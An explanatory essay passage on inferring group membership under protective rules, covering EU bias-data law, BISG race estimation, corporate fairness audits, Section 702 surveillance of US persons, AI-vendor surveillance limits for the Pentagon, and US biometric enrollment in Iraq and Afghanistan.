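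On 27 July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus replaced this exception with a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers deployers (organisations that use AI systems) and AI systems and models that are not high-risk. In these new cases, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

The European Commission had also wanted to lower the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), and legislators restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

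The amendment itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets six conditions, which closely follow the old ones:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the company uses technical limits on reuse and up-to-date security, including pseudonyms;
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents it;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
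- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the company's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

Most of these conditions guard against function creep. But the fourth, read literally, seems to stop a company from giving the data to an independent auditor. Andrus and Spitzer's team discuss trusted third parties as a way to reassure people who don't trust the company.

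Article 4a gives the companies it newly covers a permission, not a duty. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The permission already applies so that they can prepare.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American companies and regulators often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that came out of research on health disparities. It combines census data on the racial mix of people with a given surname and on where members of each group live.

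P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means you still have to scale the results so they add up to 100%. In the exact formula, the last term is P(place | race, surname). BISG leaves out the surname, which assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is often false, because relatives share surnames and live near each other.

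Suppose 60% of people with a woman's surname are white, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, 10 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 3 in every 100,000 others. These figures are invented.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Residents per 100,000 of the group | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 14% |
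| Black | 0.35 | 10 | 3.50 | 82% |
| Other | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 4% |

If she moved to an area that is home to 4 in every 100,000 white Americans and 1 in every 100,000 Black Americans, with the last figure unchanged, the estimated probability that she is Black would drop from 82% to 12%. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on this weakness, which shows that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

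A tester can give each person the most likely label or use the probabilities as weights. With weights, the woman in the first neighbourhood counts as 0.82 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a white one. Some states record voters' self-reported race, so researchers can measure how often the most likely label is wrong. The first two columns of figures below come from *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), and the last comes from Xin and colleagues' data on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina.

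| Voters' actual group | Missed using surname and place | Missed when first names are added | Missed in North Carolina, with first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8% | 5% | 9% |
| Black | 29% | 23% | 35% |
| Hispanic | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| Asian | 36% | 29% | 43% |
| Other | 75% | 70% | 87% |
| All voters | 15% | 12% | 19% |

The overall error looks tolerable mainly because most voters are white. The method misses minority voters far more often, and they are usually the people the test is meant to protect. Adding middle names cut the overall error in the 2021 study to 10%, so even testers who infer race have some reason to gather more data about each person. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) corrects the false assumption about relatives by using state voter files, which are also registries.

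These errors can make a measured gap too small or too large. In North Carolina, 22% of the people the method labelled Black were white, which pulls the average for the "Black" group towards the white average and hides part of any real gap. But errors also vary by neighbourhood, which can exaggerate the gap. Xin and colleagues matched voters to typical car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when the researchers used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when they used estimated race. Mislabelling alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71. The distortion may be smaller in other settings, because here both the premiums and the race estimates depend partly on where people live.

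Marriage causes another kind of error. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, a surname-based estimate may assign her his race, as *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out. If women in such marriages vote or borrow differently from others in their group, the error biases the result, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

### Meta's housing ads

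In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over the algorithms that decide which Facebook users see housing ads. The government alleged that the algorithms violated the Fair Housing Act by relying partly on characteristics such as race and sex. A court approved a settlement six days later, according to the US Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta agreed to stop using one of its audience-selection tools for housing ads and to build a system called the Variance Reduction System.

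"Variance" here means the difference between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who see it. The system tries to make the two groups match by age, gender and estimated race, according to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*. If a fifth of the eligible users were probably Black but only a tenth of the views so far had gone to Black users, the system would try to raise that share. Meta estimates race with BISG. It also adds random noise to the group totals to make it hard to work out any one person's data, a technique called differential privacy. Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads.

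Outside researchers tested the system with real ads and found that it reduced the differences. But *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* identifies serious gaps in the settlement. The settlement counts views rather than the people reached, so showing an ad ten times to one Black user counts as much as showing it once to ten. Meta can also close a gap by showing a housing ad to fewer white users, without showing it to more Black users. The system raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people overall.

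An outside firm, Guidehouse, was to review Meta's compliance, according to Marketing Dive. Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system going since then.

The settlement caused Meta to estimate race for this purpose, but the practice was not new to the company. As Andrus and Villeneuve note, Facebook had already inferred users' "ethnic affinity", and it faced a public backlash when this came out.

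### Airbnb's bookings

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in the United States in 2020, working with civil rights and privacy groups, to find out whether guests of some races had more trouble booking a place to stay. The project measures perceived race. A host who discriminates is reacting to a name and a photograph, so a stranger's guess at a guest's race may be more useful than the guest's own description. Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that the first results used guests' first names and profile photos from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests.

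An outside organisation makes the guesses about race. To hide individuals, Airbnb uses k-anonymity, which makes each record look the same as at least k−1 others. If k were 5, someone who knew a guest's other details could narrow the search to no fewer than five records. But if all five guests had the same perceived race, that person would still learn it, so a second rule, p-sensitivity, requires each group of matching records to include several different perceived races.

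According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the figures were 94.8% and 96.2%. Airbnb points out that the gap nearly halved, from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The relative gap in failure rates shrank less. Attempts by guests perceived as Black were 46% more likely to fail in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and still 37% more likely in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). Much of the narrowing in percentage points came from booking becoming easier for both groups.

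Airbnb let more guests book instantly without a host's approval and made pending requests harder for hosts to overlook. After finding that guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews, it also let people who travel on someone else's booking receive them. Airbnb needed racial data to find the problem, but these changes apply to all guests and don't require it to know a guest's race when they book.

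The 2023 figures appear to be the latest results. In the update, published in December 2024, Airbnb described the tool as still in use.

### How LinkedIn hides its estimates

LinkedIn has gone further to avoid creating a list of members' races. Only about 6% of its American members have told the company their race, too few for most tests. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe a process that splits the work between two teams:

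1. The testing team estimates race probabilities with BISG. It adds members' own answers, after changing about 5% of them at random so that no single answer is certain to be true.
2. Both teams encrypt their data. They match records using scrambled member numbers, then delete the numbers.
3. The testing team calculates group totals from the product team's encrypted scores without being able to read them. This is possible because the encryption lets a computer add numbers while they stay encrypted.
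4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and LinkedIn deletes the data on individual members.

LinkedIn rejected an earlier design that would have stored the estimates. The company tested two ranking systems and found no statistically significant disadvantage for any group it examined. The result is only moderately reassuring, because errors in BISG can hide real differences and one test combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the design protects members better from a careless or curious employee than from a decision by the company.

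### The case against collecting the data

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that gathering demographic data can expose the people it is supposed to help, because the same data can be used to discriminate against them. Government agencies increasingly ask companies for their data, and a list made for a fairness test might help someone decide whom to deport. The categories may not fit the people in them either, since BISG uses only the handful of groups in the census. People also change their behaviour when they feel watched. Far fewer Grindr users shared their HIV status on the dating app after learning that the company had passed this information to analytics firms.

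Missing data can also do harm, as the same authors acknowledge. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American state and local authorities left race out of their records. The omission largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until data collection and inference improved.

The danger is greatest with lasting, named records, which officials have used against minorities before, and much smaller with estimates that a company deletes the same day. But a company can make these estimates without people's consent or knowledge. Deleting them also protects people less than it seems to, because a company that keeps names and addresses can produce the estimates again. Refusing to run BISG protects users very little too, since anyone who obtains the company's customer list could run it.

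Better methods will increase this risk for small minorities, whom BISG now mostly fails to identify. *ℓBISG* (2026) estimates membership in groups that the census name tables don't cover, using lists of names associated with those groups. Companies could use this to test for bias against more groups, but someone could also use it to find those groups' members.

### Why companies guess instead of asking

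Where the law doesn't require records, anti-discrimination rules have mainly led institutions to estimate people's group membership rather than record it. American lending offers an unusually good comparison because mortgage lenders and car lenders have the same duty not to discriminate, but only mortgage lenders must record race, and they do. The consumer finance regulator used estimates of borrowers' race in a series of car-loan cases, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. People in finance told Andrus and Spitzer's team that their own institutions had followed the regulator's lead. So lists of borrowers by race came from a separate rule about records, not from the duty not to discriminate alone.

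Guessing which group people belong to is also accurate enough for much of this testing. A bias test that fails to identify 29% of Black voters can still detect a large gap between groups, whereas an age check that missed 29% of children would be unacceptable. A regulator that demanded precise measurements of small gaps would put more pressure on companies to ask people directly.

That could happen in Europe. BISG depends on American census tables, so LinkedIn leaves members in other countries out of its tests. Few European countries publish similar tables. When the duty to look for bias takes effect, a company that screens job applicants in Germany may have no good way to estimate their ethnicity, and may have to ask some of them. Article 4a would allow this, as long as the company deleted the answers afterwards.

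## Surveillance limits that protect only Americans

American intelligence agencies can collect a foreigner's email from an American company without a warrant if the foreigner is abroad. They generally need a court order to target an American. An email address doesn't show its owner's nationality, so the agencies have to decide who is foreign, much as a company testing for bias has to decide who is Black. They rely heavily on the presumption that a person abroad is foreign unless something suggests otherwise. In 2026 the same distinction between Americans and everyone else came up in a dispute over what the Pentagon could do with AI models.

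### Section 702 and the "US person"

Before the internet, the government usually needed a warrant to intercept communications inside the United States and did not need one abroad. Then foreigners began using American email services, which put their messages on American servers, where the warrant rule applied. Congress responded in 2008 with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under it, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the agencies' procedures once a year instead of approving each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence.

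US persons are citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they are, as well as American companies and some associations. A British student on a visa in Boston is not a US person, but the law still protects her because agencies may not intentionally target anyone they know to be in the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) also lists a ban on targeting someone abroad to reach a particular person in the country.

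### How an analyst decides that someone is foreign

The National Security Agency (NSA) must therefore assess each target's location and nationality. NSA (2023), a heavily redacted set of procedures, describes the process. Analysts consider the lead that brought the person to their attention and whatever the agency's databases already hold about the person's location, and they can make further checks. No single kind of evidence is compulsory, but the analyst must reach a reasonable belief from all the circumstances, cite the sources for it, and explain why the target is likely to have foreign intelligence. Someone checks that the citations are there before collection starts.

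When NSA has no specific information about someone's nationality, it presumes that they are not a US person if they are abroad or their location is unknown. It still can't target someone whose location is unknown without a reasonable belief that they are abroad. But NSA treats anyone known to have held permanent residence as a US person until it establishes that the status has ended. These rules have been fairly stable. The court found the 2024 procedures identical to those of 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the 2025 procedures repeated ones it had already approved.

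The presumption is statistically reasonable. Suppose that 10 million Americans live abroad among nearly 8 billion other people, or about one in 800. If NSA knew nothing else about a person, it should give them an American's protection only if wrongly targeting an American were at least about 800 times as bad as failing to target a foreigner. But the chance of being American is much higher for some targets, such as those who use an American email service and write to relatives in the United States, because Americans abroad are more likely than most people to do these things.

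An American whom the NSA mistakes for a foreigner normally doesn't know it, so they can't complain and show a passport as an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can. This secrecy removes the usual way that mistakes lead to stored identity documents, but it also prevents the people with the best evidence of a mistake from correcting it.

NSA has nevertheless kept some records of protected people. The 2009 version of its procedures, which the Guardian published in 2013, described a list of phone numbers and accounts that the agency believed Americans were using. Analysts checked new targets against the list to avoid targeting Americans by accident. This small protective registry covered only numbers and accounts that NSA had already come across. The government has withheld so much of the 2023 version that it is hard to tell whether the list still exists.

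### What happens after a mistake

Once collection begins, analysts may search the target's messages for signs that the person is in the United States, plans to go there or is a US person, so the limit on surveillance gives NSA a reason to read those messages more closely.

If NSA finds that it has targeted an American, it must stop collecting without delay and report the incident to the Justice Department and ODNI within five business days. It can also consider whether another part of the law would allow the surveillance to continue. NSA must purge anything it obtained by intentionally targeting a US person, or by targeting someone it did not reasonably believe to be abroad. If it made an honest mistake about location, the messages fall under the general rules on what the agency may keep and search.

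The Justice Department reviews every targeting decision, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, an official explainer. This review should catch analysts who ignored evidence that a target was American or failed to record it. It is less likely to catch the mistaken targeting of an American when there was no such evidence, because the file will show that the analyst applied the presumption correctly.

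### How many Americans?

Most of the controversy is about Americans whom nobody targeted. If the NSA targets a foreigner, Mallory, and she writes to Alice in Chicago, the agency gets Alice's messages too. This is called incidental collection. Agencies can later search the stored messages for Alice's name or address without a warrant, which critics call a backdoor search.

Since before Section 702 became law, legislators have asked how much incidental collection occurs under it. *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2022) reports that early versions of the bill would have required regular estimates. The Bush administration said these would be impossible, so Congress required the agencies to report an estimate only if they found a way to make one. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall asked for a figure in 2011 and 2012, and officials said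 they could not produce it. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, called the amount of incidental collection "one of the biggest open questions" about Section 702. The board described an impasse over how to measure that amount and recommended publishing other statistics in the meantime.

The agencies then seemed to change their minds. After leaders of the House Judiciary Committee asked for an estimate in April 2016, the Director of National Intelligence personally oversaw work on one. His successor, Dan Coats, told senators in February 2017 that he would make it a priority. Four months later Coats announced there would be no estimate. He explained that analysts would have to work out by hand which people were Americans, which would take up the analysts' time and further invade those people's privacy. He added that he would welcome advice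 from anyone who knew a better way.

This objection has some merit. The NSA doesn't routinely look up the nationality of people who write to its targets, and doing so for all of them would mean investigating many people who had done nothing to attract attention. It could also produce a list of Americans who correspond with foreign intelligence targets, which would be much more dangerous than leaving a question from Congress unanswered.

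But an estimate doesn't require knowing everyone's nationality. A random sample of 1,000 messages would show the share involving Americans to within about three percentage points, and analysts could discard the names afterwards. Agencies also identify Americans when the information is useful to them. They normally replace an American's name in intelligence reports with a phrase such as "a US person", but other agencies can ask for the name. In 2025 NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests, according to ODNI, which attributes the sharp rise that year to a single report about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Looking up a few hundred people once, to tell Congress how a surveillance law works, seems a modest intrusion by comparison.

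The lack of a count of Americans' messages has made the programme harder to oversee. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board returned to the subject in 2023, it found that agencies collected Americans' messages all the time but kept no data on how often (Fortune, 2023). In 2024 the government asked to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, with targets who need not have any link to a foreign government. The court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages would not be foreign intelligence, and noted that many of those might concern Americans. It rejected the first application in February 2025 and approved an amended one in April, but it had no count from the existing programmes to judge the scale by.

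### Counting people without identifying them

Kulshrestha and Mayer, computer scientists at Princeton, took up Coats's invitation. NSA knows which addresses appear in the messages it collected but often doesn't know where their owners are. Email companies know roughly where their users are, but NSA can't show them its list without revealing its targets, and privacy law generally forbids them to hand over customer records without a legal order. Kulshrestha and Mayer propose a method that compares the two sets of records while keeping each side's secret from the other.

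The agency supplies the address of each person, other than a target, who sent or received a collected message, along with the number of messages for that address. Each company supplies the addresses it believes people in the United States are using. If A is the agency's list and C₁, C₂ and so on are the companies' lists, the calculation finds the size of

A ∩ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …),

meaning the addresses on the agency's list that also appear on at least one company's list. It also adds up the messages for those addresses. Suppose the agency has 12 messages involving Alice, 30 involving Boris and 3 involving Carla, and the companies place Alice and Carla in the United States. The result is two addresses and 15 messages.

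The parties get there without showing each other their lists:

1. The agency scrambles each address with a secret key and puts it in a large table, in a slot that the address itself determines. Next to it goes the encrypted number of messages. The agency fills the empty slots with random values, so that companies can't tell which ones are real.
2. The table passes from company to company. Each one combines its own addresses with the matching slots. The mathematics preserves a hidden relationship where the addresses are the same and produces random values where they differ, but the companies can't see which has happened.
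3. The last company locks each encrypted number with a key based on the contents of its slot, shuffles the slots and returns them.
4. The agency can open only the slots that matched. It counts them, but because of the shuffling it doesn't know which addresses they belong to.
5. The agency adds the numbers from those slots while they are still encrypted. All the parties must then cooperate to decrypt the total.

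Kulshrestha and Mayer tested the method with four parties holding about four million addresses each. The calculation took about 24 minutes on a powerful server. It missed about 8% of the matches because two addresses sometimes fell into the same slot in a table. In smaller tests, doubling the table's size roughly halved this error. Real lists could be hundreds of times longer, but the calculation would run only about once a year.

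The result would still be a rough estimate. It counts addresses, not people, so someone with three accounts could be counted three times. It uses location in place of nationality, which leaves out an American student in Paris and includes a French tourist whose email company places her in New York. Companies may have the wrong location for some users, and the figure would depend on which companies took part. The basic design assumes that the agency doesn't secretly work with one of the companies to find out who matched, although a modified version would prevent this. These problems don't seem serious enough to make the figure useless to Congress, which has had no such estimate.

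The method answers the privacy objection well, but officials had other reasons to hesitate. Intelligence professionals told the researchers that agencies might worry about breaking surveillance law, and companies feared lawsuits. The researchers therefore asked Congress to order a pilot and protect the companies from liability. The campaign group Restore the Fourth, in its web post *The NSA Promised a Public Estimate of Section 702 Surveillance*, describes the Princeton method as a reliable way to estimate the scale of incidental collection and asks where the promised figure is. Eighteen years after Congress passed Section 702, the public doesn't know whether the government uses it to collect the messages of thousands of Americans or millions.

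### An expired law that still operates

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after attempts at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, as ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation celebrated in McKinney (2026), *Victory! 702 has Expired!*. But collection continued, because the court had approved a new one-year certification in March and the law allows collection until that runs out. Until then, companies must still hand over messages, according to McDaniel (2026), *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, though some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this in court.

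In November the heads of American intelligence and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, were pressing for renewal before the new Congress arrived. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill. The other main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the stored messages for information about an American.

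A warrant rule would require agencies to know which searches concern Americans, but they already have to record every search term they associate with a US person. The FBI used 7,413 such terms in 2025, and three other agencies used a combined 7,724. These records are lists of Americans the government has taken an interest in, and auditors need them to check whether each search was justified. They are far smaller than a list of everyone whose messages the agencies hold.

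The American Prospect (2026) reported that the surveillance court had ordered agencies to re-engineer the tools they use to filter messages to comply with the rules on searches about Americans. The court's opinion was still secret in May, so it is unclear what the change involves. If a tool has to apply special rules to Americans automatically, the agencies may need to specify which accounts belong to Americans.

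Courts have also lacked information about searches. In United States v. Hasbajrami, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that incidental collection was lawful. But it could not decide whether any searches for the defendant's messages had been reasonable, because even the classified record contained too little information about them, so it sent that question back to the lower court.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI would let the Pentagon do

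Section 702 limits what the government may collect. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what the government could do with data it already had or could buy. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for "mass domestic surveillance" and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement on 26 February that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

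Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. The extracts it published allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. Critics pointed out that existing law permits much monitoring. A few days later OpenAI published stronger wording, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covered deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies.

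### How a model could know who is American

Suppose an analyst gives a model a file of phone locations bought from a data broker, with device numbers, coordinates and times. The data would show that a phone spends every night in Houston, but not whether its owner is a citizen, a permanent resident or a student on a visa. If the file included names and addresses, the model could guess the owner's status from them, much as American companies estimate race. But it would then have to analyse the people it was supposed to leave alone.

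The Pentagon would know more, including where it bought the file and what it wanted to find out. This is enough to enforce a limit on a type of use. To enforce a rule against building movement profiles of everyone in an American city, somebody has to recognise the task and the place, but doesn't need to know anyone's citizenship. Anthropic's exception was largely this kind of limit, although "mass" would need a definition. A monitoring system could flag a request to track 100,000 phones in Houston without identifying their owners.

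A limit on whose data the military may analyse is harder to apply. If the rule protects only US persons, an agency could argue that it may monitor foreign students in Houston. To do so without breaking the rule, the agency would first have to separate them from citizens and permanent residents, probably with immigration records. Protecting everyone in the country would make that sorting unnecessary, but it would also stop the government from monitoring some foreigners whom it might otherwise monitor lawfully.

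The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's terms makes it less likely that the Pentagon will have to check everyone's status. But as in Section 702, which uses the same word, an analyst who doesn't know that a dataset contains Americans can more easily say that any surveillance of them was unintended. OpenAI said it would run its own classifiers to check that the Pentagon respected the limits. These would have the same trouble recognising Americans as the model does, though they should find prohibited tasks easier to spot. The Pentagon could also log each dataset's source and the purpose of each analysis, so that an outside auditor could look for domestic surveillance without first compiling a list of Americans.

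## The American biometric enrollment of Iraqis and Afghans

The NSA presumes that a stranger abroad is not an American and therefore lacks an American's protection. In war, the presumption favors protection. The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and aim only at fighters and other military targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The United States accepts the principle of distinction but never ratified the protocol, and the Pentagon rejected the presumption of civilian status in its law of war manual until it revised the manual in 2023.

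In a conventional war, uniforms are the main way to tell combatants from civilians, but insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan didn't wear them. Porter (2019), a Marine officer who had run the biometrics programme in southwestern Afghanistan, explains in *Biometrics* that the insurgents blended in with local people because they could not compete with American forces militarily.

Ordinary clues don't help much against such an enemy. Suppose 1 in 100 men in a district is a fighter, and soldiers see a man do something that is 20 times as common among fighters as among civilians. The probability that he is a fighter rises only to about 17%. If they instead find his fingerprint on a bomb, which is 10,000 times as likely for a fighter, the probability rises to 99%. These figures are invented, but they show why an army would want physical evidence that points to one person. A fingerprint is useful only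 if the army knows whose it is, which is the basic case for enrolling people in advance.

### From a checkpoint to a database in West Virginia

According to a July 2011 New York Times report reprinted in India's Deccan Herald, Marines first tried mass enrollment in 2004 in Fallujah, an Iraqi insurgent stronghold, where people could enter or leave the walled-off city only if they gave their biometric data. Later that year, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in a dining tent at an American base in Mosul, and commanders ordered strict identity checks for Iraqis and other foreigners entering bases. General David Petraeus greatly expanded the scanning when he took command in Iraq in 2007. In Afghanistan, enrollment began in earnest in 2006, according to *Biometric-Enabled Intelligence in Regional Command-East* by Pendall and Sieg (2014), who both worked on the programme.

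In the standard procedure Porter describes, a soldier took ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph of the face, and noted who the person was and why the soldier had enrolled them. This took about 20 minutes. The military's first system was bulky and needed constant power, so it suited detention centres and base entrances. A two-pound handheld device called HIIDE let patrols enroll people in the field, and special forces mostly used a third device, the SEEK II.

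The records went to the Defense Department's central database in West Virginia. A patrol first had to move them from the HIIDE to the larger system, which usually took three or four days and sometimes up to ten. Special forces had satellite links and could get an answer within minutes. Ordinary patrols relied on a watchlist stored on the device, which had so little memory that commanders had to choose which list to load.

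Technicians collected fingerprints and DNA from bombs, and software compared these traces with the records of enrolled people. Analysts put anyone they considered a possible threat on the watchlist, with one of six instructions: detain, question, assess, disqualify, deny or track. A commander then decided whether to pursue the person.

The programme was a precedent for AI targeting rather than an instance of it, because software did the matching and people made the decisions. The software estimated only whether two fingerprints came from the same finger, whereas Israel's Lavender system later estimated whether people in Gaza were fighters.

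### "Enroll everyone"

The US Army's *Commander's Guide to Biometrics in Afghanistan*, published in April 2011, advised outposts and checkpoints to collect data from as many local people as possible. When soldiers cordoned off an area, they were to "enroll everyone". Wide enrollment helps with matching because soldiers can't identify a bomb-maker from a fingerprint until the bomb-maker is in the database. Pendall and Sieg report that the share of operations producing a match rose substantially as the database grew.

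Afghan enrollment was slow at first. The U.S. Army's *Biometrics giving Afghans an identity* reported a little over 200,000 enrollments in 2009 and another 210,000 during part of 2010, with a goal of 1.65 million. By July 2011 the total had passed 1.5 million.

| | People enrolled by July 2011 | Share of population | Equivalent share of males aged 15 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 1.5 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 6 |
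| Iraq | 2.2 million | 1 in 14 | 1 in 4 |

These figures are from the New York Times. The last column divides the number of people enrolled by the number of men of fighting age, so it somewhat overstates the share of those men who were in the databases. At 20 minutes each, enrolling 1.5 million Afghans would have taken about 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work for one person.

Asia Times gives a higher total for 2011, about 4.8 million records from the two countries, perhaps because soldiers recorded some people more than once. The Pentagon eventually aimed to enroll 80% of Afghans, according to Informed Comment (2021). It is unclear how close it came, and later public totals for the two countries are hard to find.

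*Conference maps the way ahead for biometrics in Afghanistan*, an American military news release from October 2010, described enrollment as "entirely voluntary on the part of law-abiding Afghan citizens" (O'Brien, 2010). Detainees had no choice, and neither did anyone who wanted a job with the police, the army or an American base. According to The New York Times, an Afghan or Iraqi could avoid the scanners only by almost never leaving the village and never seeking government services. The word "law-abiding" also pressured people to agree, since refusing could look like a sign of guilt.

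Some officers wanted to enroll more people. Marines and other troops ran free medical and dental clinics for Afghans, and Porter saw these as missed opportunities to enroll the patients.

### Protecting civilians or finding enemies

American officers often said that enrollment would help innocent people. According to O'Brien's release, the database "will separate law-abiding Afghans from insurgents and criminals". Captain Michelle Weinbaum, an operations officer in the task force that ran the programme, told the Army's news service that a record was "also proof of non-involvement" and could help a man find work. Colonel Craig Osborne, who commanded the task force, noted that Afghanistan had not held a census since 1978. He wanted the Afghan government to know who its citizens were so it could provide them with services.

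A clean record is weak proof of innocence because it shows only that nobody has yet linked the person to an attack. Under the presumption of civilian status, a farmer shouldn't need a record to be safe. Enrollment could still protect people sometimes. Soldiers could check that they had the right man before detaining him, and a fingerprint on a bomb let them look for one person instead of raiding a whole village.

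The officers also wanted biometrics to help find the enemy. Osborne wanted "identity dominance", which would let Afghan and foreign forces "precisely target terrorists and insurgents". Petraeus praised the data for showing who had made a particular bomb, "enabling subsequent targeting". Pendall and Sieg write that the overall purpose was to deny insurgents anonymity and make security operations more effective. In 2012 the GAO, Congress's audit office, described the purpose as identifying enemy combatants and linking people to events such as bombings. The commander's guide combined the two aims. Brookings' *The enduring risks posed by biometric identification systems* reports the guide's advice that knowing who lived in a village helped "to separate the locals from the insurgents", and that biometrics improved targeting.

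Lieutenant Colonel Michael Shrout proposed the most ambitious version of the idea at an Army staff college, in *Biometrically Supported Census Operations as a Population Control Measure in Counterinsurgency* (2011). He wanted a census of the whole population to build a searchable directory of people's biometrics, locations and backgrounds. The theory came from David Galula, a French officer who had served in Algeria. Galula divided a population into a minority that supports the government, a minority that supports the insurgents and a large group waiting to see who wins. Soldiers counting people house to house would also learn which group each person belonged to. The government could then organise its supporters, win over the undecided and isolate the insurgents' supporters.

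Shrout accepted that this would take many people. He cites a historical guideline of about 13 soldiers, police and contractors per 1,000 inhabitants, which would mean roughly 400,000 in a country of 30 million. He also warned that the census must not lead to killing people simply because they belonged to a certain group. The army would still have a "burden of proof" to show that someone was an enemy. That is close to the presumption of civilian status, but Shrout presents it as a limit on how soldiers may use the census, not as the reason for holding one.

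American forces enrolled people mainly to find enemies, though they also aimed to protect civilians. By 2010, homemade bombs were the leading cause of casualties among American and allied troops. That year the Marine command in southwestern Afghanistan made biometric collection mandatory in all combat operations and moved the programme from its intelligence staff to the team responsible for countering bombs. The watchlist reflected the same priority, with six instructions for dealing with suspects.

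So the case only partly meets the standard for blaming a protective rule. The principle of distinction was much older than the programme, but the officers mainly gave other reasons for collecting the data, and an army losing soldiers to hidden bombs would have wanted it anyway. The principle did make the data more valuable, because an army willing to punish whole villages has less need to know which villager built the bomb.

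In *Tracking and Targeting*, Karimi (2025) interprets the programme as a technique of American domination and places it in a longer history of imperial knowledge-gathering. Shrout's monograph gives this interpretation some support, since it openly presents the census as a means of control. But many of the bombs killed Afghans, so Afghans also had an interest in the bomb-makers being caught.

### Arrests, convictions and wrong matches

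The GAO found that the Defense Department used biometrics to capture or kill 1,700 people between 2008 and 2017 and to keep 92,000 off military bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security*. These totals include countries other than Iraq and Afghanistan. The department kept about 54 people off bases for every one it captured or killed, so in numbers the programme mostly served to guard bases. It is unclear how many of the 92,000 were dangerous.

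Pendall and Sieg report that the military had issued 459 wanted notices across Afghanistan based on biometric evidence from bombs, and that Afghan prosecutors had issued 305 warrants. In one case they describe from August 2011, a court tried 11 men from a district in Paktika province over a series of bombings. Laboratories had matched ten of them to 39 attacks through fingerprints and DNA, some from years earlier, and the court sentenced those ten men to between 2 and 14 years. In another case, police stopped a motorcyclist who had no papers, and an iris scan connected him to more than a dozen bombings.

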